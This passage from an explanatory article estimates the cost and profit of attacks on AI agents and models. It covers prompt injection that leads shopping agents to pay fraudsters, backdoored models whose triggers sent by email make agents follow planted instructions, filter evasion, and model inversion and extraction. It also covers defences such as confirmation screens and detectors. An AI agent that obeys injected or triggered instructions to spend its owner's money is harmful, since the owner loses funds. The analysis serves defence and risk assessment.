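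Google's defences, according to Gavish, include user confirmation and restrictions on which tools an agent can use in sequence. If nine in ten of the agents that now pay without asking had to ask their owners first, and the owners refused, the $7,000 profit would again become a $2,000 loss. But some owners will approve without looking, especially if the agent asks often and the purchase seems plausible.

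Each of these protections can make an agent less convenient. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, so it would lose income whenever a user abandoned a purchase at the confirmation screen. Fraud would also drive away customers, but the rise in credit limits came in the first week, before anyone could know how much fraud to expect.

Meta is also working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard way for personal agents to deal with businesses' agents. Osmonbekov reports that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects agents to eventually stop navigating websites as people do. Shopping agents would then read less untrusted text, though a fraudster could still set up a fake business with its own agent.

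Detectors and more resistant models reduce q. Anthropic reported that improved safeguards cut the success rate of browser attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0 to 1.4 per cent. In a different test in September 2026, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 2.64 per cent of the time without safeguards and never with the strongest ones, which check what the agent reads and what it is about to do. Those attacks were designed against an older model, so an attacker who worked on the new one might do better. The Decoder notes that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved. Even without a full solution, attacks are unprofitable if they seldom succeed and bring in little when they do.

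Monitoring also raises L. An agent's logs can show which page or email led to a payment, and the company that processed the payment may know who received the money. A thief who operates from abroad and takes cryptocurrency faces less risk.

### What agents do for the other attacks

Agents raise the return on injection the most, because the attacker only needs to place text where an agent will read it. Poisoning becomes more profitable if the attacker can use a backdoor to reach an agent's money. In the earlier example, the work cost $2,000 and the backdoor had a 6 per cent chance of reaching the finished model, but the attacker still had to get the trigger to a victim.

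An attacker could now put the trigger in the 100,000 emails. Suppose all the agents run on the poisoned model, and the trigger raises the share that follow the emails' instructions from 1 to 50 per cent. If one recipient in 100 has an agent that can pay without asking, the emails earn $49,000. With a 6 per cent chance that the backdoor works, the expected profit is $940.

If one recipient in ten has such an agent, the expected profit rises to $27,940, more than phishing earns. But this requires 5,000 thefts through the same trigger. If the developer blocks the trigger after 500 thefts, the expected profit falls to about $1,000. If no agent can pay without asking, the emails earn nothing. A backdoor that makes an agent pay might also need more poisoned documents than the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested.

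Cheaper tools, rather than agents, would make evasion more profitable. If AI cut the cost of the evasion tool in the earlier example from $5,000 to $500, the success rate needed to recover that cost would fall from 1.25 to 1.025 in 1,000. If filters recognised the tool's output after 10,000 messages, the lower cost would reduce the rate needed on those messages from 3.5 to 1.25 in 1,000.

Inversion would gain much less from cheaper queries. If queries became ten times cheaper, the cost of a usable record from the 2023 attack on ChatGPT would fall from about $33 to $3.30, before the work of checking it. That is less than the $5 median price of a victim's accounts on Genesis Market, but the record contains only contact details. Cheaper models would also help thieves search email they have already stolen. In the Enron test, each password cost at most 17 cents to find, though people emailed passwords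 more often in Enron's day. An agent's inbox is a better source of private data than its model's parameters, and a thief can reach the inbox by injection.

Criminals also gain little from extracting a model. In the earlier example, 16 million long answers from Claude Sonnet cost $1.25 million, and the resulting copy was worth $10,000 a year more to a criminal than a free model. The price of answers would have to fall by more than 99 per cent for the criminal to recover the cost within a year, and at that price using the original would be cheap too. Nor does a criminal need a copy to practise injections on, because many attacks that work on one model also work on others. Gray Swan chose the attacks in its benchmark because they work across models.

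### The record of forecasts

Gartner forecast in October 2019 that 30 per cent of AI cyberattacks through 2022 would use poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples. Apruzzese and colleagues found few reports of such attacks when they looked in August 2022.

The forecast is hard to test because it covered only AI cyberattacks, and nobody knows how many of those there were. If there were only ten, three that used these methods would have fulfilled it, even if none of them made money.

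In 2025, Carlini and colleagues forecast that criminals would use language models more as prices fell. Eighteen months later, the National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks by people using AI agents, but it described familiar methods rather than blackmail tailored to each victim. Google also bases its forecast on costs and benefits. It expects prompt injection to grow, but it is too early to judge whether it is right.

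On the example's rough figures, if agents obeyed 3.1 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on a single attempt, the injection campaign would match phishing once about 7 in 100 recipients had an agent that could pay without asking. That is roughly ten times the share of people in the United States and Canada who use Muse daily. At Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1 per cent, the campaign would earn only $7,000 even if every recipient had such an agent. The choice of model therefore matters at least as much as the number of people who let an agent spend their money.
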